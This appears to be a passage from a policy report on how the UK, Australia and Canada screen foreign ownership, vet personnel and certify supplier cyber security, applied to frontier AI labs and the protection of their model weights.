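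The Gulf funds are harder to classify because they own shares in the parent and none in the subsidiary. Britain's fifth factor should apply to them, since it covers partial ownership by a foreign government. But it is unclear whether the British subsidiary would have to report one fund raising its stake in the parent from 4% to 5%, because the policy refers to "total company stock", which could mean only the subsidiary's own shares. A cautious firm would report the purchase anyway.

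Australia treats investors from the same foreign government as associates, so it would count the funds' stakes together, as 8% of the parent. The funds should appear on the ownership chart even though their combined stake is below the 20% threshold. A fund that later raised its own stake in the parent to 10% would generally need Australian investment approval if the subsidiary's classified work made the subsidiary a national security business. Canada's exclusion rule applies to parent companies and would not cover the funds directly. But if the parent sought an American clearance instead, American officials would examine its foreign investors directly.

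The cloud provider could influence the parent more than its 15% stake suggests, because the parent could not easily train or run its models without the provider's computers. Britain's definition is broad enough to include this indirect influence, since the provider is also foreign to Britain. Australia's declaration covers only the applicant's own foreign contracts and partnerships. If the parent signed the cloud contract, the subsidiary might have to describe it under "any other factors" or leave it out. Canada's program could raise the contract while examining the chain of ownership.

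### The American alternatives

The United States has standard arrangements for firms with foreign owners. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances, who run the firm independently. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps representatives on the board, but independent outside directors with clearances outnumber them. A firm under this second agreement may need extra approval to see the most sensitive categories of material.

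These arrangements bind the owner more directly than Britain's board rule does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the foreign interest signs the mitigation agreement along with the contractor, whereas a British supplier's security clauses are in its own contract. Outside directors must also be independent of the owner, while British directors need only meet the nationality and residence rule and satisfy ISAC. The American system has drawbacks. The lawyers Brower and Capito (2025) point out that limits on collaboration between a parent and its affiliate can undermine the business case for the investment, and that an outside director whom the owner tries to remove may complain to the government about improper control.

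### What the governments keep private

The three governments publish more about the questions they ask than about how they judge the answers. In the UK, ISAC may withhold its reasons for refusing a clearance. Australia removed classified content from the public version of its policy. Defence also replaced a "suitability matrix", which may have been closer to a published scoring method, in February 2022, according to the policy's version history. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework (DSPF)* (2025), members can read the full framework, and other Australian businesses can request a version if they make a business case. Canada does not publish a list of mitigation measures or define an adverse assessment.

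Some secrecy is reasonable. If Defence announced that 15% was safe for a particular country's investors, hostile ones could buy 14.9% and seek influence in other ways. Officials also need room to treat a pension fund differently from an intelligence service's front company. But secrecy makes it hard for an honest company to design an acceptable structure before it raises money, and hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat similar owners alike. Publishing anonymised examples of conditions officials have accepted would help with both problems without disclosing how they score individual investors. The Australian Department of Home Affairs already publishes a method for assessing and reducing FOCI risks from technology vendors, so at least one of the three governments considers some openness safe.

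## The UK National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review the purchase of a company, a stake in one, or a piece of its technology, even if the company has never had a government contract. The Act can therefore apply to companies that never seek classified work and so never face the ownership checks that come with a Facility Security Clearance (FSC). Each review covers a single transaction rather than a site, and officials ask what the buyer would gain control of and how the buyer might use it.

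The Act has been in force since January 2022 and applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. The Investment Security Unit handles cases under the Act. It has worked from the Cabinet Office, but it moves to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

### Which deals need approval in advance

*The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations 2021* list 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, defence, data infrastructure and quantum technologies. A buyer must notify the government, and wait for approval, before its shares or votes in a company active in one of these sectors rise past certain thresholds. Gowling WLG's *UK National Security And Investment Act Reforms* (2026) gives them as:

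- from 25% or less to more than 25%
- from 50% or less to more than 50%
- from less than 75% to 75% or more

A buyer must also notify if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution by itself. There is no minimum turnover, so buying a five-person start-up can trigger the same duty as buying a large arms manufacturer.

Ministers can also "call in" (open a full review of) deals that nobody had to notify. This power covers companies in any sector, purchases of assets, and smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy. It lasts for five years after the deal closes, but ministers must act within six months of learning about the deal. Buyers can notify voluntarily to find out whether ministers will call in the deal.

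If a buyer closes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void and the buyer does not legally own the shares. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) puts the maximum financial penalty at £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also face up to five years in prison. A buyer that discovers its mistake can apply for retrospective validation, and the deal becomes valid if ministers approve the application.

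The government has never imposed a penalty for failing to notify. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials identified 42 potential offences of closing a deal without approval in the year to March 2026, and accepted assurances that the companies would do better. The rule that such deals are void is probably the stronger deterrent, because a later investor's lawyers will check whether earlier shareholders own their shares.

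### From notification to final order

The Investment Security Unit first checks whether the notification is complete. For mandatory notifications, this check took 11 working days on average in 2025–26, up from seven the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Once the unit accepts the notification, ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in.

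A call-in starts an assessment of another 30 working days. Ministers can extend it by 45 working days, and beyond that with the buyer's agreement. The clock stops whenever officials formally demand information or someone's attendance at a meeting. For deals that ended in a final order, the median time from notification was 99 working days on the statutory clock, but 122 working days (nearly six months) including the time when the clock was stopped.

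During the assessment, ministers can make an interim order to stop the parties from taking actions that would undermine the outcome, such as handing over technical files. At the end, they either clear the deal or make a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the deal, or unwind one that has already closed. To make a final order, they must conclude that a national security risk is more likely than not, and that the order is necessary and proportionate.

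Conditions imposed under the Act can resemble the terms of a security clearance. Examples from the law firm White & Case include requirements for information, physical and personnel security. Katten, another law firm, also lists restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data.

Outsiders learn little about how ministers decide. According to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), the government must publish notice of a final order but need not publish anything about a deal before then. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) calls the process a "black box". Investors therefore cannot study the deals that ministers examined closely and then cleared, though these would be the best guide to what ministers find acceptable.

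### Which AI companies fall within the AI sector

The current regulations define AI as technology that enables the programming or training of a device or software to do three things in pursuit of a specific objective: perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. This would cover nearly every modern AI model. But a company belongs to the sector only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for at least one of these purposes:

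- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

A start-up whose model drafts contracts is probably outside the sector. A frontier lab would have more trouble arguing that it is outside too, because its general models can recognise what is in a photograph and find flaws in software, and the lab usually trains and tests them for such abilities deliberately. Still, the definition dates from 2021 and depends on purpose, so it fits a maker of facial recognition cameras better than a company whose model can do many different things.

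The UK government began consulting on changes in July 2025 and published its decisions in March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It had proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes, and to cover more companies that develop AI, for example by creating or improving its capabilities. Some of the 25 respondents on this sector thought the draft was still too broad. Some suggested a computing-power threshold, and others wanted testing to count only if it was sensitive, such as security tests of frontier models.

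The government agreed to narrow the draft to exclude companies that use licensed third-party systems or use AI for routine business, along with certain routine modifications and tests. One of the draft's two main conditions will cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. The government did not adopt a computing threshold in its response. If the final text follows this plan, there should be fewer notifications about AI, but a frontier lab's position should become clearer, because creating AI systems is its main business.

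The data infrastructure sector will expand to include all third-party data centres, however small, so the sale of a company that hosts a lab's servers could need approval even if the lab has no new investors. Semiconductors, critical minerals and water will become separate sectors, and semiconductors will absorb computing hardware, bringing the total to 19 sectors.

The changes are not yet law. They need secondary legislation, which the government had not laid before Parliament by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*. Until that legislation takes effect, buyers have to use the 2021 definitions.

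### Cleared firms as critical suppliers

A company that holds an FSC for government work falls within another of the 17 sectors, critical suppliers to government. The regulations still call an FSC by its old name, List X accreditation. The update will change the name and add Industry Personnel Security Assurance, the status that lets a supplier sponsor its own staff for vetting. Many cleared firms also fall within the defence sector, whose definition White & Case reads as covering even indirect subcontractors to the Ministry of Defence.

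The update will also move some suppliers that handle less sensitive government data into the critical suppliers sector. The sector will cover five kinds of service provided to ministerial departments at classifications below SECRET, and will include work that "is likely to" generate OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data. An AI company that processes documents for a department could therefore count as a critical supplier without any clearance, if its service is one of the five.

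The investor must notify the government of the deal, but a supplier may not freely tell investors about its FSC. A cleared start-up raising money therefore seems to need the ministry's permission to tell an investor why the deal needs approval.

### A funding round from 20% to 26%

Suppose an American venture fund owns 20% of a London company whose models find and fix flaws in software. When the company raises more money, the fund buys enough new shares to reach 26%.

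The fund has crossed the 25% threshold, and the company develops AI for cyber security, so the fund must notify and wait. A British fund would have to do the same. Another investor that rises from 8% to 12% in the same round has no such duty. The threshold is set at 25% because, under British company law, a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, which a company needs in order to change its constitution.

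At last year's average speed, the fund should allow about eight weeks, with 11 working days for acceptance and 30 for the review. A start-up running out of cash may not be able to wait that long. Its lawyers could split the round so that the fund goes up to exactly 25% at once and receives the rest after approval. This would satisfy the mandatory rule, though ministers could still call in the first part if it gave the fund material influence.

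Officials would consider how a hostile actor could use the company's technology, who backs the fund, and how much control a 26% stake brings. A fund with a board seat and access to research plans would worry them more than one that only receives dividends. They would probably also ask about any state investor in the fund.

The fund would most likely get its approval. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the notifications reviewed in 2025–26 needed no further action. If ministers did not clear the investment outright, they might let the fund invest but forbid it to see the company's source code or model weights.

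If the parties forgot to notify the government before closing, the purchase that took the fund past 25% would be void. The company might already have spent the money, and any votes the fund had cast with its new shares could be challenged. The fund could then apply for retrospective validation.

After approval, the fund could raise its stake to as much as 50% without another mandatory notification. If the company also held an FSC, it would have had to report the fund to the Industry Security Assurance Centre earlier, when the fund's stake first reached 5%.

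### Model weights as an asset

The Act also covers three kinds of asset: land, movable property, and "ideas, information or techniques" with industrial, commercial or other economic value. Its examples of the third kind include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights easily fit this category because they are information with economic value, whether or not they also count as software.

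A buyer gains control of an asset if it acquires a right or interest that lets it use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. A licence can therefore be enough, even if no asset or company changes owner. The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was the University of Manchester's agreement to license its vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The business secretary prohibited the agreement because the technology could help to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security.

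An AI lab that licensed its weights to a foreign company would be in much the same position as the university. Other transfers of weights are harder to classify.

| What happens to the weights | Could ministers call it in? |
|---|---|
| A London lab sells or licenses them to another company | Yes |
| A UK subsidiary transfers ownership of them to its foreign parent | Probably |
| A UK subsidiary sends a copy to a foreign parent that already owns them | Probably not, since the parent gains no new right |
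| A business customer uses the model over the internet | Doubtful, since the customer receives answers and never holds the weights |
| Hackers or a disloyal employee copy them | No, since a thief acquires no legal right |

There is currently no general exemption for deals within a corporate group, and a parent that takes over ownership of the weights from its subsidiary does acquire a right. The parent's lawyers could argue that it already controlled the weights through the subsidiary and can use them no more than before. That argument would be stronger if the parent had already been using the weights freely than if the subsidiary had kept them for its own use.

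McFadden (2025), then the minister in charge of the system, announced that he would stop requiring companies to notify the government of certain internal reorganisations. This reform also awaits secondary legislation. It concerns mandatory notification, which has never applied to asset deals, so it should not affect the government's power to call in a transfer of model weights.

A multinational can avoid review under the Act through its contracts. If the parent pays its London subsidiary to do research and owns the results from the moment they exist, the subsidiary never transfers them to the parent. Even a highly important model trained in London could then be moved to California without a transaction for ministers to review.

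The Act can apply to model weights held abroad, because it covers foreign assets and intangible ones if they are used in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there. Weights on a server in Texas could qualify if the lab has British customers. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes, however, that the government means to focus on companies and assets based in the UK. An order against two foreign companies with little presence in Britain would also be hard to enforce.

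The timing of government intervention matters more for model weights than for a factory. Ministers can order a buyer to sell a factory back, but if they order a buyer to delete its copy of the weights, they cannot easily confirm that no other copy exists. Because asset deals need no advance notification, officials may hear of a licence only after the buyer has downloaded the weights. In its statement on how it uses the call-in power, the government also says it expects to call in assets less often than companies.

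### The record in 2025–26

The latest annual report covers April 2025 to March 2026. The figures below come from summaries by Clifford Chance and Goodwin and from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Call-ins, including deals nobody notified | 56 | 60 |
| Called-in deals cleared without conditions | 35 | 44 |
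| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Called-in deals the parties abandoned | 5 | 4 |

Eight of the nine final orders imposed conditions and one prohibited the deal. Only five came from notified deals, so at least four concerned deals that nobody had notified in advance. Ministers called in only six un-notified deals during the year, so this suggests that the officials who search the market for missed deals find some of the riskiest ones.

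AI was a small part of this work. Defence accounted for 58% of notifications. Clifford Chance reports call-ins in every sector except synthetic biology, so AI had at least one, but it does not list AI among the sectors linked to final orders. Five of the nine final orders involved advanced materials and three involved data infrastructure, though an order can count under more than one sector.

A buyer's nationality affects the likelihood of a call-in but does not decide the outcome. Goodwin found that buyers with links to China made fewer than 5% of notifications but accounted for 30% of call-ins. By Travers Smith's count, buyers with Chinese links were involved in 32% (about 14) of the 44 called-in deals that ministers cleared unconditionally, compared with three final orders.

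American links appeared in 28% of notifications, 23% of call-ins and two final orders, so an American buyer gets roughly average scrutiny. It also gets no formal preference. The government rejected a parliamentary committee's call to fast-track accredited "allied" capital, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors*.

The government prohibited only one deal that year, a UK joint venture between Versarien, a British graphene company, and Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, a Chinese company. A partner in a joint venture can gain know-how without buying the business that developed it, and an AI lab could set up a similar venture with a foreign company to train models.

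A more recent case shows that ministers can act long after a purchase is complete. 58.com, a Chinese company, completed its purchase of Gumtree, a British classified advertisements website, in September 2024. Ministers were concerned about access to British users' data and issued a final order two years later, on 7 October 2026. Mayer Brown's *From Classified Materials To Classified Adverts* (2026) reports that they approved the purchase on condition that Gumtree keep its existing data protections and set up a data security committee. Travers Smith's *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) notes that holding personal data does not put a company in a mandatory sector. A consumer chatbot company holds far more intimate data than a classified advertisements website, so its owners could face a similar order even if its technology were ordinary.

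These cases do not show a clear policy. In RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, Dan Spacie argues that investors cannot tell which capabilities a government concerned with sovereignty will decide Britain must control. Nine orders a year and brief published notices give them little evidence to judge from.

### Australia and Canada

The UK Act covers buyers of any nationality, whereas Australia and Canada screen foreign investors. Australian screening generally starts at a 10% stake in a national security business, compared with more than 25% in Britain. The Investment Canada Act lets ministers review foreign investments, including minority stakes, on national security grounds, but it has mostly allowed investors in smaller deals to notify after closing. This will soon change for some sectors, and the Canadian Mining Journal's *New critical path for critical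 minerals deals* (2026) describes a coming system in which investors in critical minerals must notify and wait before they close. A single funding round for an AI lab with offices in all three countries could lead to three separate reviews.

### No deal, no duty

Ministers can use the Act only in response to an acquisition. A London lab whose ownership stays the same could keep its model weights on badly protected servers for years without breaching the Act. Ministers also cannot start a review because a company's technology has become more dangerous since its owners bought it. They cannot call in deals completed before 12 November 2020, such as Google's 2014 purchase of the London lab DeepMind.

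A final order can create lasting security duties, and a lab under one may have to accept inspections and restrictions much like those on a cleared supplier. But ministers imposed conditions on only eight deals in 2025–26. They also write the conditions to address the risks of a particular transaction, so a lab might have to keep its new shareholder away from its model weights and still have no duty under the Act to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

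## Who may be cleared: nationality, residence and the international AI workforce

All three governments vet the people who will handle classified material as well as the firm's owners, because checks on owners cannot stop an employee from copying a secret file. Britain mainly considers how long someone has lived in the country. Australia normally requires citizenship, and Canada asks for up to ten years of verifiable background. These rules restrict an AI lab that recruits worldwide more than a shipyard that hires locally.

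### The vetting levels

The British levels in the table come from *National security vetting* (2024), the government's guide to clearances, and the residence periods from the Home Office's *Security Checks*, which advises the interior ministry's own applicants. The Canadian levels follow the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get security clearances for my employees?*

| Country | Level | Access it allows | Main checks and usual history |
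|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), not a clearance | OFFICIAL; exceptionally, supervised access to SECRET | Identity, right to work, unspent convictions, three years' employment |
| UK | Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Sensitive sites, people at risk of attack, information useful to terrorists | BPSS plus full criminal record and MI5 records; three years in the UK |
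| UK | Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | CTC checks plus credit history; five years in the UK |
| UK | Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET codeword material | SC checks plus a full financial review and interviews; ten years in the UK |
| Australia | Baseline | PROTECTED | Citizenship, as a rule |
| Australia | Negative Vetting 1 | SECRET | Citizenship, as a rule |
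| Australia | Negative Vetting 2 | TOP SECRET | Citizenship, as a rule |
| Australia | Positive Vetting | The most restricted TOP SECRET material | Citizenship, as a rule |
| Canada | Reliability status | Protected A and B; an enhanced version covers Protected C | Five years of verifiable background |
| Canada | Secret | CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET | Ten years of background |
| Canada | Top Secret | TOP SECRET | Ten years of background |

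Britain's BPSS and Australia's Baseline have similar names, but BPSS is an employment check that the employer carries out, while Baseline is a full clearance from the national vetting agency. The nearest Australian equivalent of BPSS is the workforce screening standard that DISP members must follow, which includes a police check, character references and at least five years of address history. Canada's reliability status falls between BPSS and Baseline, since it covers only Protected material but the government decides who gets it.

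An AI lab could run checks much like BPSS on all its staff now, because they rely on documents and on criminal record disclosures that many employers already request. It could not fully replicate the checks for CTC and above, in which officials search police and MI5 records, because a private company has no access to MI5's records. The in-house clearance in the draft SL5 standard would presumably lack a search of MI5 records too.

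Vetting officers interview every DV applicant, but most SC applicants never meet one. According to *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024), the government's guidance for applicants, the DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, past drug use, foreign travel, hobbies and general political views. Officers also speak to referees.

People who will never read a secret document can still need an SC, because the government also requires it for posts whose holders could do as much damage by other means. An engineer who administers a SECRET network might hold such a post. An enhanced SC, which sits between SC and DV, is for certain designated posts, including some that give access to specified information systems. It adds an interview and questionnaires about finances and internet use.

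Britain reviews an SC after at most ten years if the holder's firm has a Facility Security Clearance, or seven if it does not. DV lasts up to seven years. These are long gaps, and the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) acknowledges that vetting gives only a "snapshot". The firm's managers therefore have to notice if a cleared employee runs into debt or acquires a worrying new associate.

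### Citizenship, residence and exceptions

Applicants do not generally need British citizenship to get a British clearance. In *Vetting explained* (2025), the government tells them that it now reserves relatively few posts for UK nationals. It still considers nationality and overseas connections, especially connections with countries that have difficult relations with Britain.

Residence is a more common obstacle than nationality. Vetting is largely a search of British records, which contain little about someone who arrived last year. Depending on the level, officials also check the applicant's partner, recent former partners, parents and partner's parents. If the whole family lives abroad, a clean result may mean only that British records contain nothing about them.

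The residence rule can therefore exclude British citizens. A British researcher who has just returned to London after six years at a lab in California would not meet the five years of UK residence usually required for SC clearance, while a Brazilian colleague who has lived in Cambridge for eight years would. Officials would still weigh the colleague's nationality and ties to Brazil, but they would have a longer UK record to examine.

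Britain has no published waiver procedure for people who do not meet the requirements. The Home Office says that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, and the Cabinet Office lets decision makers judge whether what they can check gives them enough assurance. This flexibility helps researchers from countries whose authorities answer British enquiries, but it also makes outcomes hard to predict, so a lab cannot safely promise a recruit that she will be able to join a classified project.

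In Australia, a person must normally be a citizen with a background that officials can check to be eligible for a clearance. Anyone who does not meet these conditions needs a formal waiver. For a DISP member's employee, the Australian Department of Defence must approve the waiver under criteria for exceptional circumstances, which are not in the public DISP policy. A firm's security officer can request the clearance but cannot waive the conditions.

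Canada requires ten years of verifiable background for Secret clearance, while Britain normally requires five years of residence for the equivalent level. Officials can sometimes verify a job or an address in another country, so a background requirement need not exclude recent immigrants as strictly as a residence requirement would. In practice, this depends on whether foreign employers and police forces reply to enquiries.

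A foreign national with clearance may still be barred from some material on a project. Governments restrict some documents to their own citizens, and Britain marks these UK EYES ONLY. A French engineer with SC clearance could work on most of a SECRET project and still have to leave the room when her colleagues discussed one of these documents.

### The nationality of security officers

The rules are stricter for the people who run security at a cleared firm. In Britain, the Board Level Contact and both security controllers must be British. Dual nationals qualify if one nationality is British, subject to unspecified restrictions. The UK Ministry of Defence sets no nationality rule for the Cyber Security Officer, which is surprising because that person may have wide access to the firm's systems.

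Australia and Canada also want citizens in these posts, though Australia's public policy does not exclude dual citizens. A firm's Chief Security Officer in Australia must be senior, so an American lab that had staffed its Sydney office with managers from California would have to promote or hire an Australian citizen into a senior role.

These posts are a small share of a lab's jobs, so they should not be difficult to fill. The rule gives each government at least one person at the firm whom it has vetted and who owes it allegiance, but it does not guarantee that this person will prevail in a dispute with a foreign parent company.

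### Refusals and appeals

According to *Government security vetting*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, assessors weigh favourable and unfavourable information against the needs of the post, so there is no pass mark. Honesty counts heavily, and officials may refuse or withdraw a clearance because an applicant hid something they would have overlooked had it been disclosed.

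Individuals have better protection than firms in Britain. A supplier that loses its right to sponsor vetting cannot appeal, but an employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the department and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. Contractors' employees have the same right. Job applicants without an offer do not, and national security may prevent officials from telling them why they failed.

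### Delays, past and present

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the Cabinet Office unit that carries out the checks, has had an average workload of 164,700 CTC and SC cases and 17,900 DV cases a year since 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) shows that the unit fell far behind in 2022. The target was to finish 85% of new cases on time, according to The Independent's *‘Unacceptable’ vetting delays hampering national security, says watchdog*.

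| Type of case | Performance in 2022 | Latest public information |
|---|---|---|
| CTC and SC | 15% within 25 days in September; 36% in November | Minister says targets are met; no figures |
| DV | 7% within 95 days in April; 54% in November | Minister says targets are met; can take over six months |
| DV renewal | Average of 255 days in November, against a target of 200 | Minister says targets are met; no figures |

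In November 2022, UKSV still had 268 fewer full-time staff than the 1,145 it thought it needed, despite extra recruitment. It had also written off £2.5 million on a failed attempt to modernise its computer systems.

In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2025) reported that UKSV had completed its recovery program in April 2024 and was meeting its targets at every level. The Institute for Government also found that performance had improved, but warned that DV could still take more than six months. UKSV can meet its targets despite such delays because a target that covers 85% of cases sets no limit on the slowest 15%.

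Outsiders cannot test the minister's claim. Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, declined a member of parliament's request for the average time at each level. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, also refused to disclose the longest waits, saying that detailed figures could prejudice national security. That reason is hard to accept for simple averages, since auditors published closely related figures in 2023. UKSV also regularly reviews its targets with the departments it serves, so today's targets may be easier or harder than those it missed in 2022.

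The system may soon change again. In March 2026, the Cabinet Office announced a review of national security vetting after the case of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington (press release, *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime to tighten appointment and vetting*). The case concerned a political appointment, but contractors could also wait longer for clearance if the review makes vetting stricter for everyone.

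Canada says a properly completed request takes 7 to 120 business days (nearly six months), depending on its complexity. The wait will probably be nearer the upper end for a researcher who has lived in several countries, because officials have more to verify.

### How many of 500 researchers could be cleared

The effect of these rules on a lab depends on where its researchers have lived. National statistics on AI researchers would be a poor guide to any one company, because they combine universities, start-ups and large labs, which recruit differently. A lab would need to count its own staff by length of UK residence, and separately by nationality.

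Suppose a London lab has 500 researchers, and a sponsor agrees that all of them need an SC. The numbers that follow are assumptions and do not describe a real lab:

- 270 have lived in the UK for at least five years
- 40 have lived there for between four and five years, and reach the fifth anniversary at an even rate over the coming year
- 190 have lived there for less than four years
- each SC takes three months, including the paperwork
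- one applicant in ten withdraws, fails or takes too long

The first group can apply immediately. Of the 40 people in the second group, 30 reach five years within nine months, which leaves enough time for vetting. That makes 300 applicants. After the one-in-ten loss, 270 researchers, or 54% of the total, are cleared by the end of the year.

Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably.

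| Assumption | Applicants | Cleared within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original lab, usual residence guidance | 300 | 270 (54%) |
| Officials also accept a quarter of those who fall short | 350 | 315 (63%) |
| Only British citizens may apply, and 200 of the 300 are British | 200 | 180 (36%) |
| Lab with more recent recruits: 150 with five years' residence and 40 close to it | 180 | 162 (32%) |

Processing speed matters much less here than residence. If UKSV cut the wait from three months to one, six or seven more people from the second group could apply in time. The shorter wait would not help most of the 190 researchers who arrived more recently. More vetting staff would therefore help labs that hire mainly in Britain but do little for those that hire mainly abroad.

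The Cabinet Office allows employers to make conditional appointments while vetting continues, subject to a risk assessment, and a lab could put uncleared recruits on unclassified projects. It would then have two groups of researchers who could not freely discuss their work with each other.

### Protection against coercion, and its costs

A foreign government can pressure its own citizens in ways it cannot pressure other people. It can threaten relatives at home, refuse to renew a passport or offer a good job to someone who hopes to return. An AI researcher with access to valuable model weights would be an obvious target. Considering nationality in clearance decisions also spares some employees this pressure, since a hostile intelligence service gains little by threatening someone without access.

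Citizenship is only a rough measure of that risk, however. A naturalised British citizen whose parents live under a hostile government can face the same threats as a foreign national. A strict citizenship rule would let her through but stop a Norwegian with no vulnerable relatives. Britain's case-by-case approach can distinguish between them if officials can find out enough about each person's family. Where they can't, residence is a more defensible test than citizenship because it reflects how much evidence officials have.

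A person's citizenship is also no guide to their greed, resentment or ideology. Douglas Springhall, whose case led Britain to tighten its checks during the Second World War, was a British Communist. Vetting officers look for debts, dishonesty and secrets that could expose someone to blackmail, which are as common among citizens as among non-citizens.

Nationality limits harm a lab because a small number of researchers may account for much of its progress. If one of them cannot be cleared, the classified project loses that person's help, and the researcher may prefer an employer with no such restrictions. The lab could also start to favour applicants who look easy to clear, even for jobs that need no clearance. British policy discourages one form of this by stating that employers should not normally expect applicants to hold a clearance already.

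Applicants also risk discrimination in the vetting itself. The government tells its assessors to keep personal and cultural bias out of their judgements. But the Institute for Government cites a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that found most vetting officers were "still white, male, and middle-aged" and drew on their own backgrounds. That finding concerned DV in the intelligence agencies, so it may not apply to the shorter SC process.

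Nobody regularly collects data on the diversity of clearance holders. Without it, neither officials nor their critics can show whether applicants of different origins are treated fairly. Publishing refusal rates by nationality and clearance level would reveal little about any individual case, as long as the groups were large enough.

### Clearing only the people who can reach the weights

A lab could avoid much of this burden by requiring clearance only for staff who can copy its model weights. If 60 of the 500 researchers needed that access, the lab could choose them from the 270 it could clear within a year. The other 440 would use the model through an internal service that does not let them copy the weights.

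To do this, the lab would first have to find every copy of the weights, including any still on researchers' laptops. It would also have to include the engineers who run its servers, manage its passwords and maintain its backups. Some of them could copy the weights more easily than the scientists who trained the model.

Some research is hard to do from outside. Scientists who study a model's internal workings need to examine its weights or the calculations they produce, and those who train a new model handle unfinished versions every day. The lab could give them secure machines that prevent bulk copying, but it would have to build the machines and accept slower work.

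State vetting would also need a legal and administrative basis. Individuals cannot apply for a British clearance themselves, and a sponsor must confirm that the post requires one. Commercial weights are unclassified, so access to them does not currently create an obvious need for clearance. But the Cabinet Office already allows vetting outside government, in parts of the national infrastructure and in industries regulated for security. Ministers could plausibly extend it to designated posts at AI labs without classifying the weights.

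Even then, uncleared researchers would know the lab's training methods. If the lab decided to protect those methods as well as the weights, the number of people who needed vetting would rise again.

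## Cyber security certification for defence suppliers

Vetting and site accreditation mainly protect material at SECRET and above, but most of the government information that suppliers hold is less sensitive. Suppliers often keep this information, which includes drawings, delivery schedules and test results, on their ordinary office networks. Officials who accredit SECRET networks do not inspect these systems, so Britain, Australia and Canada each have separate cyber security rules for them. Those rules matter to a frontier lab because its commercial model weights are also unclassified data on company computers.

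### Britain sets a level for each contract

Britain's scheme is the Cyber Security Model (CSM). Version 4 took effect on 3 December 2025, under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025). The ministry's *Cyber Security Model* describes the process, which starts when a ministry project team assesses the cyber risk of a contract and gives it a Cyber Risk Profile, from Level 0 to Level 3. The supplier must meet the controls for that level and answer a questionnaire about them. If it subcontracts, it carries out another risk assessment, which gives the subcontractor its own profile. A contract clause, DEFCON 658, makes these duties binding.

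Defence Standard 05-138, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024), contains the controls. The ministry ranks "substantial" risk above "high" risk.

| Level | Assessed risk | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very low | 3 | Cyber Essentials certificate, data protection compliance, resilient systems |
| 1 | Low to moderate | 101 | Staff background checks, yearly penetration tests, logs kept for 12 months |
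| 2 | High | 138 | Cyber Essentials Plus, security leadership from the board, yearly tests of whether data can leave the network unnoticed |
| 3 | Substantial | 143 | Round-the-clock monitoring, threat intelligence, automatic detection of altered software |

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic measures such as firewalls and software updates, and the Plus version adds hands-on testing. Level 3 adds only six controls to Level 2, one of which replaces a weaker Level 2 control.

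A supplier that cannot meet its required security level can submit a Cyber Improvement Plan. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* (2025), the supplier must state in the plan when it will comply or why it can't. The ministry can therefore award a contract to a firm with known weaknesses, which keeps small suppliers in the market but leaves their networks exposed in the meantime.

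From June 2021, the ministry paused the annual review of questionnaires and stopped requiring suppliers to pass the rules down to subcontractors, except at the highest risk level. Reviews resumed only with version 4, on each contract's anniversary, so some questionnaires may have gone unchecked for more than four years.

### Which systems the British rules cover

Version 3 of the UK Ministry of Defence's cyber security rules for suppliers protected information that belonged to the ministry or related to its work. Version 4 also covers the supplier's own business-critical operations, which the ministry's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) defines as those whose loss or compromise would materially harm the supplier's ability to operate. The standard protects any data the supplier needs for those operations, whoever owns it, which could bring a lab's commercial systems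 within the rules.

An AI lab cannot serve its customers without the weights of its commercial models, so those weights should count as critical to its operations. The case for an unreleased model is less clear, because the lab could keep trading without it, even though it may be the most valuable thing the lab owns. Each supplier decides which of its operations are critical and justifies its choice.

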